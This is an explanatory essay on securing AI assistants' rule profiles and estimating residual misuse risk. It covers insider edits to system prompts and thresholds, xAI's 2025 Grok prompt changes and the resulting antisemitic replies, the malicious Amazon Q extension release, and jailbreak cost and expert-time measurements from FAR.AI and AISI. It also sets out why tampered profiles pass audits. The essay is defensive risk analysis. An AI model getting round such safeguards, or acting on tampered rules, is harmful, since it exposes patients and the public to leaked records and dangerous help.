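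If software helps to write the rules, some will be wrong from the start. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (Wessner, Meuser and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which staff ask in everyday language for access to parts of a computer network, and a language model turns each request into a rule. At the best accuracy measured, 98.7%, about 6 of the 450 requests in the benchmark would produce a wrong rule. The system therefore doesn't let the model change the live settings, and asks the owners of the affected services to approve each proposed change.

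Loading rule profiles can bring in rules from people who have no editing rights. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) reports a fault in the software behind Amazon's Q coding assistant. If a user opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, the software could automatically run commands from the project's configuration files.

When an agent's profile fully replaces the underlying model's, as in Microsoft's service, the agent's owner can remove a check that the model's owner set. Rule updates have a similar weakness. *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in several coding agents, a party trusted only to approve single actions can also change the standing rules.

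### What one edit can do

An edited profile affects everyone who uses the product. Wessner and colleagues call the range of a change's unintended effects its "blast radius". They point out that in common access control systems, one modified rule can silently affect an unlimited number of users and resources.

Editing the profile takes little skill, since raising a threshold means typing a different number. The edit stays in force until someone reverses it, while a jailbreaker has to send a new prompt for each answer. It can also disable several protections at once, because the pharmacy's two classifiers, its model and its permission check all take rules from the same profile.

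Those protections can all work correctly and still fail to stop this attack. If the administrator adds the ordering tool to the permitted list, the permission check allows the order and logs it as permitted. An auditor who compares the log with the rules in force will find that every action complied. To discover the problem, the auditor has to compare the rules in force with the rules the hospital approved.

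In an invented example, a service receives 1,000 prohibited requests a day in one category, and its filter misses 1% of them. If an insider switches that category off in the rule profile for 16 hours, about 667 prohibited requests pass the filter instead of about 7. An expert with a reliable jailbreak who makes 50 requests a day to a similar service with an intact profile gets at most 33 answers in the same 16 hours.

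Both numbers grow in proportion to time, so over the same period the edit lets through about twenty times as many requests as the expert's jailbreak. But the two may not last equally long. An expert who goes unnoticed for two weeks gets 700 answers, more than the 16-hour edit allows. If staff restore the profile after one hour, the edit lets through only about 42 requests.

The example also counts requests that pass the filter, and the model may still refuse them. If the model refuses 90% of what reaches it, the edit produces about 67 harmful answers rather than 667. Counting answers also ignores differences in harm, though one answer to an expert who can use it might do more damage than hundreds to curious visitors.

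### Three changes to Grok's instructions

The best-documented changes to a live rule profile happened in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. In February, someone added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee who thought the change would help had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Users noticed the instruction because xAI let them read the prompt. Babuschkin wrote that xAI then reverted it immediately, and that Musk was not involved.

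At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on the social network X. The bot began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects, such as business software. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the statement in which xAI called the change unauthorized. xAI said that whoever made the change had "circumvented" its existing review process for prompt changes. It promised to publish its prompts, add checks to prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It did not name the person or explain how the change got past the review.

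Babuschkin's account suggests that in February an employee could change the live prompt without a second person's approval. By May, xAI had a rule requiring review, but someone with access could still bypass it. Both accounts come from xAI, and nobody outside the company has confirmed who made the changes or why.

The third change was an accident. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated code that runs before the Grok bot on X. The update added a set of instructions that the company had stopped using. The bot then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

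According to a copy of xAI's full statement on the page *Groks instructies*, staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and ran experiments that traced them to three instructions. One told the bot that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply in an engaging way, like a human. Together, these made the bot repeat the extremist views it found in users' posts. None of the three mentions extremism, so a reviewer might well have approved them.

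xAI switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m., giving increased abusive use as the reason. The faulty instructions had been active for 16 hours, including at least three after staff noticed the problem. The abusive use also matters for the invented example, which assumes a steady 1,000 prohibited requests a day. Once people learn that a product has stopped refusing, many more will probably try it.

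The company had tests that should have made such a failure less likely. It tests each new model alone, and then with the system prompt and tools, before connecting it to the bot. The July update did not change the model, which may be why these tests did not catch the failure. The monitoring team that was promised in May did not prevent it either, since the failure was first observed the next morning, according to the statement.

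### An attack through an official release

Amazon's Q Developer extension adds an AI coding assistant to Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing code. In July 2025 an attacker outside the company obtained an access token (which works like a password for software) that had more permissions than it should have had. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository. Amazon's release process then automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

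The attacker wanted to give the assistant a harmful prompt. *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), a record kept by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes code meant to call Amazon Q's command-line tool when the user opened the extension. The code failed because of a syntax error, and AWS found no changes to customers' systems. AWS replaced the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. INCIBE rates the severity as medium, which fits the code Amazon shipped, but a more careful attacker would have written code that ran.

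This attack added a prompt to a product rather than changing a customer's rules, but it is relevant to rule profiles because vendors often deliver prompts and default settings to customers through the same kind of release. The attacker needed only write access to a repository that the release process trusted, not a job at Amazon or skill in jailbreaking.

AWS seems to have learned of the attack from security researchers, whom it credited with reporting it, according to a repost of the bulletin's first version. In that version, AWS wrote that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change. In the version of 25 July, AWS acknowledged that Amazon had distributed the malicious code.

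### When a changed profile does the most damage

Theft of the weights is worse than an edit to the rules that someone soon notices, because a hospital can restore a profile in minutes but a developer cannot recall stolen weights. A thief who makes 50 requests a day to a private copy of the model will exceed 667 answers within two weeks, and can continue for years. But restoring a profile does not undo any leak of patient records in the meantime, and a supplier may already have shipped the morphine.

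Protections that do not read the profile, such as a classifier that the developer runs, also limit the damage. In the pharmacy, adding the ordering tool to the permitted list is not enough to place an order, because the ordering service still rejects the assistant's account. If the administrator controls both the list and the account's permissions, though, he can change the permissions too in another minute.

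The model's own training is another such protection. Willison (2025) relays the software developer Ian Bicking's argument that a prompt change could not explain Grok's behaviour in July. Bicking said that a small prompt change can't push other companies' models into racism, so xAI must have taken a looser approach to safety. He offered no measurements, but Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.5 strongly resisted plainly harmful system prompts is consistent with his argument. However, the instructions that xAI blamed were not plainly harmful, and models may be less likely to resist such instructions.

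A changed profile is the most damaging kind of compromise when many people use the product, the profile contains the only effective rule against the harm, and the edit goes unnoticed for long enough. This may be the case for patients' records at the pharmacy, because the rule against revealing them is local and a request for a record looks routine once the instruction to refuse it is gone. A changed profile would leave the developer's refusals and classifiers for nerve agents in place, so stolen weights would be much worse for that danger.

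### Signatures and second approvers

A digital signature is the usual protection for a stored profile. After the reviewer approves a profile, the approval system hashes it and signs the hash with a secret key. Each time the assistant's software loads the profile, it recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone with a stolen storage password raises a threshold from 0.7 to 0.9, the hash changes and the check fails. The software should then keep using the last valid profile or stop. If it continued without a profile, an attacker could remove all of the profile's rules by corrupting the file.

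An old profile still has a valid signature, so an attacker could reinstall a version from before the hospital blocked a category. A version number inside the signed file prevents this if the software refuses any profile with a lower number than the last one it loaded. Staff who need to restore an earlier version can re-sign its text under a higher number.

A signature does not cover anything that other software adds after the check. xAI's July update appended instructions from another part of the system, so a signature on the approved prompt would have remained valid. A signature also does not help if the release system signs whatever is in the repository, because it would sign an attacker's changes too.

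Requiring two people to approve each change would have stopped the employee in February, if software had enforced the rule. xAI already had a review process in May, but someone could get around it. Two-person approval is much stronger if the loading software rejects any profile without two signatures, because the assistant then won't use a profile that skipped review.

Two signatures do not protect the hospital from an approver who colludes with the author or signs without reading. An approver may also miss one changed number in a long file. The approval system can help by showing only the changed lines, along with some recent requests that the new rule would have treated differently.

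The requirement also slows urgent repairs. A hospital can reduce the delay by letting one person tighten a rule and requiring a second signature only when a change would permit something new. Fei and colleagues give a formal basis for this arrangement. They prove that software that doesn't record who wrote each rule can safely accept changes from a partly trusted party only if everything currently forbidden stays forbidden. Software that does record this can also let each party remove restrictions that the same party added. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, doesn't store a rule's author, so a user who reads the settings later can't tell who wrote each rule. Checking whether a change loosens anything is easy for a threshold or a list of tools, but an exact check can take impractically long for complicated patterns of permitted commands.

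*A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (Medam and Quinelato, 2026) derives network rules for a car factory and a battery plant. According to the paper, ISO/IEC 27001 requires the organisation to approve and review each rule and keep evidence. But Medam and Quinelato found no equivalent in the standards they cite for tying access to a particular version of the policy.

A badly written rule can pass all of these checks. Suppose the chief pharmacist wants to help doctors and adds an exception to the profile: "Answer questions about lethal doses if the user is a health professional." The administrator approves it, both sign, and the assistant loads exactly the text they agreed on. The signatures show only that both editors approved the rule, and because the assistant can't verify anyone's profession, any visitor who claims to be a nurse gets an answer.

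### Checks on the running assistant

Hash comparison checks whether the rules in use match the approved ones. A monitoring program calculates the hash of the running profile and compares it with a reference value that the editors cannot change. For the system prompt, the program must hash the operator's complete instructions as the model receives them, after all the software has added its parts. Comparing only the stored file would have missed xAI's July fault. The program must leave out the visitor's message and anything else that changes with each request, or the hashes would never match.

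Comparing hashes shows only whether an installed file matches the approved one, so it can't detect malicious code in the approved file itself. AWS published the hash of version 1.84.0 so that customers could identify the bad release. Before that warning, a customer who compared hashes would have found that the installed copy matched Amazon's official release, because the official release contained the malicious code.

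Publishing the prompt allows outsiders to look for harmful rules. This worked for xAI in February, when users found the line and complained. It failed in July because the instruction about offending people was missing from xAI's published prompt history, as Willison noticed. The company updated that public repository by hand, so it could differ from the live prompt. He recommended that xAI update it automatically whenever the live prompt changed.

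Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared companies in November 2025 and found published system prompts from Anthropic and xAI, but none for the frontier systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Anthropic's commitment did not cover models that customers use through its API, and its published prompts left out tool descriptions. Even a complete prompt would not show the thresholds or tool permissions, which an insider could change without editing the prompt.

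Test requests can reveal a harmful change in any of these settings. After each change, software sends the assistant a fixed set of questions whose correct treatment is known, and raises an alarm if the assistant answers one it should block. After the July fault, xAI similarly replayed the posts that had triggered the bad replies. Tests should also run on a schedule, since the July update did not change the prompt file and might not have triggered a test tied to that file.

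The hospital needs some test questions that score just above each threshold. If the pharmacy's administrator raises the threshold for requests from 0.7 to 0.9, a question that scores 0.75 will pass and reveal the edit, but a blatant one that scores 0.98 will still be blocked. Someone other than the two editors should keep the list of questions, because an editor who knows them can write rules that block those and little else. The hospital will also miss an exception that applies only to the attacker's account, unless it can run the tests under that account. It would find the chief pharmacist's bad rule only if the tests included a question from a person who falsely claims to be a nurse.

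A sudden lack of blocked requests is another warning sign. The service in the invented example normally blocks about 41 prohibited requests an hour in the category, so even one hour without any would be conspicuous. The signal is much weaker at a small hospital. In the pharmacy's invented month, the input classifier blocks 180 requests at the current threshold, or about 4 every 16 hours. If they arrive at random, about 2% of 16-hour periods will contain none. An alarm triggered by 16 hours without a block would therefore give a false alarm nearly once a month, and staff might learn to ignore it.

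Once someone finds a bad change, the damage depends on how fast staff can reverse it. In the invented example, 667 requests pass if the reversal takes 16 hours, 42 if it takes one hour, and 7 if it takes ten minutes. Seven is no more than the filter normally misses in 16 hours. To reverse a change in ten minutes, the hospital needs a tested earlier version ready to load and a person on duty who may load it without asking anyone. xAI could switch off its bot centrally, but Amazon had to ask customers to remove version 1.84.0 and update because it could not switch off copies they had already installed.

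### Rules that no profile can weaken

Detection and rollback still leave a period in which the wrong rules apply. Fixed minimum rules limit what can go wrong during that period, because a customer's profile can add to them but not relax them. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this arrangement for agents that take serious actions, such as transferring money. A Root Policy contains the minimum rules, an Operational Policy contains the everyday rules, and both must permit an action. The Operational Policy may require more evidence before an action, but it cannot remove, weaken, rename or reinterpret the Root Policy's requirements.

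If the pharmacy later allows its staff assistant to place orders, the Root Policy could require proof that a pharmacist has approved each order of a controlled drug. This minimum rule would still apply even if an administrator deleted the approval step from the everyday profile. Wu and colleagues also tie each decision to the policy versions behind it. If a rule changes between the approval and the order, the system refuses the order or decides again, so an attacker can't use an approval given under different rules.

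The design has had little testing. Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, built a small demonstration for financial transfers. All 34 prepared cases and 15 further checks gave the specified result. They state that these results do not show that the system is ready for real use, or that every action passes through the check. Minimum rules, like any reference monitor, require every action to pass through the check.

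Coding agents already have a simpler form of the same idea. Fei and colleagues describe several tiers of rules in Claude Code, including one that only an administrator controls and that replies to permission prompts cannot change. A rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that allows it, regardless of tier.

Software can combine whole profiles by the same principle. If it always takes the stricter setting, the combined profile blocks every category that either profile blocks (*B*₁ ∪ *B*₂), uses the lower of the two thresholds (min(*t*₁, *t*₂)), and permits only the tools on both lists (*P*₁ ∩ *P*₂). The table shows the result for an invented hospital-wide profile and the pharmacy's profile after the administrator has tampered with it.

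| Setting | Hospital-wide profile | Pharmacy profile after tampering | Combined profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked categories | self-harm; controlled drugs; patients' records | none | self-harm; controlled drugs; patients' records |
| Threshold for requests | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| Permitted tools | look up stock; book appointments | look up stock; place orders | look up stock |

The administrator has gained little. The threshold has risen from the pharmacy's usual 0.7 to 0.8, so a few more attacks will get through, but every category is still blocked and the assistant still can't place orders. If the most specific profile replaced the others, all his changes would have taken effect.

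*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to a chain of profiles for the platform, the team, the user and the agent. When one agent passes work to another, the second can't run under looser rules than the first. When a team publishes an agent for others to use, the system freezes the profile that the reviewers saw, so that a later edit can't silently replace it. In the evaluation, the system intervened in 94.8% of events that broke a rule, and agents completed 86.9% of their tasks. No agent had a looser profile than the agent that called it. Tripathi and colleagues tested how well the system followed their own definitions, but not whether attackers could defeat it.

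Software can compare numbers and lists, but it can't reliably tell which of two paragraphs is stricter. If the hospital's system prompt limits the assistant to questions about medicines, and the pharmacy's instructs it to help with whatever the visitor needs, the software can only give both texts to the model, and the result depends on how the model interprets them. Some conflicting rules also can't be ranked by strictness. For example, one profile may require the system to keep all conversations for an investigation, while another requires it to delete them for privacy.

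Because the stricter profile wins, anyone who can edit one profile in the chain can add a broad category and stop the assistant from answering anything. Visitors would complain within minutes, so this is much easier to notice than a rule that has become too loose. It could still be a serious attack on a hospital that depends on the assistant.

Somebody also has to be able to change the minimum rules. If the pharmacy's administrator can edit the hospital-wide profile too, the combined profile in the table gives no protection against him. Giving control to the cloud company solves that problem, but a corrupt or careless employee there could then weaken the minimum for every customer. The cloud company's minimum also has to suit all its customers. It can forbid help with nerve agents, which none of them needs, but not morphine orders, which other hospitals may use the same model to place. The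 rule against morphine orders therefore has to remain in a profile that somebody at the hospital can edit.

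## Where the residual risk lies and how it is estimated

The pharmacy still has at least two weak points. Staff can edit one of its rules, and an expert may get a forbidden answer past the classifiers. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains once all protections are in place. Estimating it requires knowing how often each kind of adversary tries, how often the attempts succeed and how much damage a success does. Safety tests mostly provide evidence about success, usually as the money or time that testers spent to break a protection.

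### The price of a universal jailbreak

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI security, published estimates of what it costs to break the leading models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started with 67 techniques, most adapted from public sources, which can be combined in over 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by one experienced tester.

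The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If at least half succeeded, it tried 24 more, and if at least half of those succeeded, it ran the domain's full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

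| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Timm and colleagues describe the expert's advantage as roughly tenfold. The expert tried half as many combinations as the random search but had about 6 times as many successes against Grok and 13 times as many against Gemini, so each combination was about 12 times as likely to work on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini. The expert left out techniques that rarely help and favoured those with a good record. This strengthened attacks on weak points that random search had already found, but revealed no new kinds of weakness. Someone who obtained the expert's list of good techniques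 would therefore gain much of the same advantage.

The $58 estimate assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so the pharmacy's curious visitor could not buy a jailbreak for that price, even though she could afford it. Timm and colleagues present the costs as a comparison between models, not as prices that every attacker would pay.

### How the cost formula works

The averages in the table spread the cost of testing over all the jailbreaks found, but an attacker may need only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what one would cost. They imagine an attacker who takes combinations in random order and tries each on eight requests. The attacker discards any that work on fewer than half, and runs the others on 103 requests in total to confirm that they are reliable. The expected cost is

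*c* × [8 + *s*(103 − 8)] × (*V*/*W*) × *R*

Here *c* is the average price of a query, and *s* is the share of combinations that pass the first screen. *V* is the number of combinations tested and *W* is the number expected to pass both stages, so *V*/*W* is the average number the attacker must try. *R* is greater than 1 because it corrects for near-duplicates. A random search is less likely to find a working jailbreak early if ten of them are variants of one idea than if they are ten separate ideas.

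Suppose a query costs two cents, 10% of combinations pass the screen, one in fifty is universal and *R* is 1.5. The attacker makes 17.5 queries per combination on average, and the expected cost is 0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5, or about $26. Without the screen, every combination would need 103 queries and the cost would be about $155.

With the real data, one universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. Changing the formula's settings shifts the dollar figures substantially, but Grok remained the cheapest to break and Gemini the next cheapest at every setting tested.

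### Why "none found" is not a guarantee

If no jailbreak turns up, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues therefore replace the zero with a statistical upper limit. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 would work, since (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. From this they calculate that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least $14,200. The same figure applies to every domain for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and to biology for Grok and Gemini, so we can't use it to tell which of these is hardest to break. Many jailbreaks could also remain undiscovered, because 3 in 1,000 of 100 million combinations is 300,000.

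The automatic graders add another uncertainty, because they missed 23.6% of the answers that human labels counted as successful. If they miss that share evenly, a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests will score about 69%, below the 75% cut-off. In biology they missed a third, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67% on average. The expert's combinations still produced ten universal jailbreaks in that domain for the older Grok 4.3, but grading errors may have hidden others. Timm and colleagues acknowledge the problem and argue that it doesn't change the ranking of the models.

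The most important limit is that the tests excluded adaptive attacks, which query the model repeatedly and adjust to its replies. Timm and colleagues left them out because running such a search for every combination would cost too much, and they note that these attacks can work especially well against the best-defended models. AISI's automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers is of this kind. In June 2026 *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* reported on four families of automated attack, covering 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from adaptive searches. The study covered ten categories of harm, many less closely guarded than weapons, so its results don't contradict FAR.AI's, but they suggest that FAR.AI tested Fable 5 with the attacks it resists best.

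GPT-5.5 allows a more direct comparison because FAR.AI and AISI both tested it. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, but AISI had earlier developed one in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger version. AISI could not verify the final fix. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, as relayed by the security vendor Penligent, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

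Counting jailbreaks also requires agreement on what qualifies as one. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that someone claimed to have broken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks by severity. According to SecurityBrief UK, the scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and uses four measures, including how much capability the attacker gains and how broad that gain is. Such grades would be more useful for estimating harm than a simple count, which treats a jailbreak that yields one vague answer the same as one that supports a whole intrusion.

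### How long experts need

AISI measures robustness in hours of expert work, and its testers may adapt their attacks. In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though the time needed to find them had risen sharply for some systems.

| System and type of request | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| A leading system from 2024–25, biological misuse | 10 minutes |
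| Another leading system, released six months later, biological misuse | over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 in 2026, cyber misuse | 6 hours |

For the earlier system, the expert only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness. The later one required a new jailbreak and about forty times as much work. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop something similar. However, seven hours is a single working day, which would be little obstacle to the pharmacy's funded team. The figures also come from individual systems, so they don't establish that every new model takes longer to break than the last.

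Companies have improved protection mainly where they have spent money on it. *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies's talk on AISI's work, contrasts five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful content. AISI also compared models' scores on a science exam with their resistance to attack and found an *R*² of 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. The hospital therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be safer. It also shouldn't apply the five-hour figure to patients' records or controlled drugs, which developers may guard much less closely.

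### When several layers fail together

A service with several layers can let through far fewer attacks than any one layer would alone. Suppose the trained refusals, the input classifier and the output classifier each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three.

Now add a 1% chance that one shared cause disables all three. If *q* is the chance of the shared cause and *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the separate failure rates, the chance that everything fails is

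*q* + (1 − *q*) *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 1.1%

The shared cause makes total failure about eleven times as likely. A fourth independent layer of the same quality would reduce the chance of total failure only from 1.1% to 1.01%, whereas halving the chance of the shared cause would reduce it to 0.6%.

Several layers can fail together if someone edits a rule profile they all read, or if a switch is faulty, like the one that turned off both blocking and logging for Anthropic's contractors. They can also fail together without any fault if a request looks harmless to both the model and the classifiers. When Sharma and colleagues replayed their testers' prompts, for example, the output classifier missed a quarter of those that had already got past the other two layers. Analysts need such conditional rates because a classifier's average performance on all attacks may be a poor guide to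 its performance on those that get past the other layers.

Testers can measure such overlaps by attacking the whole system. Estimating *q* is much harder, because testers normally attack a system that is working as intended. Suppose the hospital wants to estimate the share of days on which a shared fault disables its layers. After 300 days without such a fault, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 fault-free days, or more than eight years, and the software would have changed many times by then.

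### From test results to an argument for safety

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) sets out five steps for deciding whether safeguards are good enough:

1. State the requirements, including which adversaries the safeguards must stop and what the developer assumes. For the pharmacy, one requirement might be that no member of the public can obtain another patient's record.
2. List the safeguards. Some act on requests and answers, some keep dangerous users out altogether, and others, such as a programme for reporting jailbreaks, keep the first two kinds working over time.
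3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient, for example from expert attacks, fixed tests and automated attacks. AISI wants outsiders to produce or review some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so.

The justification in the final step can be a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows a UK defence standard in defining this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The simplest safety case for a model is that it lacks the ability to cause the harm. Once it has that ability, the developer has to argue that the safeguards keep the risk low.

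*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works out such an argument for an imaginary developer. The adversary is a novice with less than $30,000, and a misuse attempt is a project on which the novice spends more than two weeks. The developer must show that the expected harm its assistant adds is below a threshold *T*.

The developer first hires a red team, people paid to get around the safeguards, and gives them a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative. For each tester, it records how many requests the assistant has fulfilled after each hour of effort. Banning testers would interrupt the work, so the developer instead tells them when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty. Another team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account. The result is *E*(*r*), the total time needed to get around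 the safeguards for *r* requests.

The next part of the method, which Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, converts this time into risk. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year, *a*, the damage per success, *D*, and the distribution *f*(*t*) of how long people persist before giving up. They also estimate *p*(*t*), the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds. The annual risk is

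*aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates this risk once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the guarded assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

To find *p*(*t*) for the guarded assistant, the developer starts from the curve for an unguarded one and adds the time lost to safeguards. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day, then *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days without safeguards and *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with them. The developer assumes that the chance of success is the same after those two periods.

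### A small worked estimate

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a novice makes one request a day to an unguarded assistant, and getting past a guarded assistant's safeguards adds two days per request. Work that takes 30 days with the unguarded assistant then takes 90 days with the guarded one. Suppose also that the unguarded assistant gives the novice a 0.1% chance of success after 10 days, 1% after 30 and 3% after 60. The guarded assistant then gives a 1% chance after 90 days.

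| Time before giving up | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success with unguarded assistant | Success with guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 90 days | 30% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 180 days | 10% | 2% | 10% | 3% |
| Expected successes in 100 attempts | | 0.41 | 3.1 | 0.66 |

With 100 attempts a year and damage of $10 million per success, the unguarded assistant would add (3.1 − 0.41) × $10 million, or about $27 million a year. The guarded one would add (0.66 − 0.41) × $10 million, or $2.5 million. If the threshold *T* is $5 million, the developer may release the guarded assistant.

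If someone then publishes a universal jailbreak that removes the extra two days, the added risk will eventually rise to $27 million, but not immediately, because novices still need weeks or months to finish their projects. When Clymer and colleagues simulated such a sudden failure with example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold. Their hypothetical developer keeps testing after release and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month, which would be soon enough in that simulation.

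### Where the estimate is weakest

Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters and some false assumptions, though they write that a developer can choose values that overstate the risk. The red team supplies only the evasion time. Experts have to judge how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much damage they will do, and an error in *a* or *D* directly changes the result. If 1,000 people a year make an attempt instead of 100, the guarded assistant in the example adds $25 million and fails the test. Consistently pessimistic estimates would avoid underestimating the risk, but they could lead a company to restrict a harmless product.

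The model also assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. A helpful assistant might also encourage more people to try, or make a successful attack more destructive. Another assumption is that novices make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, but real novices could skip the questions the assistant refuses and find those answers elsewhere.

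The one-month response works only against slow projects. Clymer and colleagues leave open what to do about harms that need just a few requests or a few days. Many of the pharmacy's risks are like this, since one answer can reveal a patient's record. The hospital has to rely on preventing the first success in these cases, because it doesn't have the long delay that the example safety case depends on.

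The final claim in the safety case is that the safeguards will stay in place. This claim relies on the developer's commitments and an expectation that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove them. That expectation does not cover a dishonest employee of the developer, and it would be a poor assumption for a hospital whose administrator can edit the rules.

### Ratings of twenty governance mechanisms

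The uplift model covers only novices. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling models after deployment against a wider range of adversaries. Fifteen of them rely on technology already in commercial use, but Ansari finds them ready only if the deployer cooperates and the user's capability is low to medium. None of the twenty is adequate against a state-level deployer with high capability.

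One author assigned these ratings by judgement rather than from the results of attacks. A second rater checked seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreed exactly on five and was one step stricter on the other two. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. This check covered only the ratings of each mechanism's readiness for use, not the judgements about adversaries. The conclusion about hostile deployers is still plausible, because a deployer that controls the servers can interfere with most of the mechanisms that run on them.

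### Who and what accounts for the remaining risk

Expert users remain a risk because they can reuse a universal jailbreak across requests. In the worked estimate, each request delays the novice by two days, so the total delay grows with the size of the project. An expert who spends seven hours on a universal jailbreak can then ask as many questions as the project needs. Over a project of several months, the guarded assistant is almost as useful to that expert as an unguarded one. Account bans and rapid repairs can force the expert to spend more time on evasion, so their speed may matter more than making the first jailbreak take an hour longer.

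Weakly protected rival models limit what any careful developer can achieve. Timm and colleagues warn that someone refused by one model can look for another that will help. If a rival in the worked estimate already offers the same help as the unguarded assistant, about 3.1 successful attacks will occur each year whether or not the careful developer releases its product. That developer could truthfully report that its own assistant adds almost no risk, although the public is no safer. A safety case for one model is therefore not an estimate of the total danger.

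Rival models include some with public weights, whose safeguards users can remove. Davies estimates that these are fifteen times easier to compromise than closed systems. In 2026 AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. So strong safeguards on the best closed models may keep a given cyber attack capability from the public for only about half a year. AISI argues that this delay is still valuable because it lets defenders repair their systems before attackers get the same help.

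The published estimates largely leave out insiders. FAR.AI attacked models through their ordinary interfaces, and AISI's five steps exclude the theft of models. In the uplift model, the pharmacy's administrator has an evasion time of about a minute for every protection he can edit. To estimate its own risk, the hospital would need to know the chance that one of the few people who can edit its protections turns dishonest or loses a password, and red teams cannot measure that by typing prompts. The hospital can only make a rough guess and check whether its decision would change if the true chance were ten times higher.

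Shared causes of failure are also hard to measure, but the hospital can look for them without knowing how often they occur. For each person, password, setting and supplier, it can count how many layers would fail if that one went wrong. In the pharmacy, the administrator's password would rank near the top, as would the cloud company, which runs the model, the filters and the store that holds the rules.
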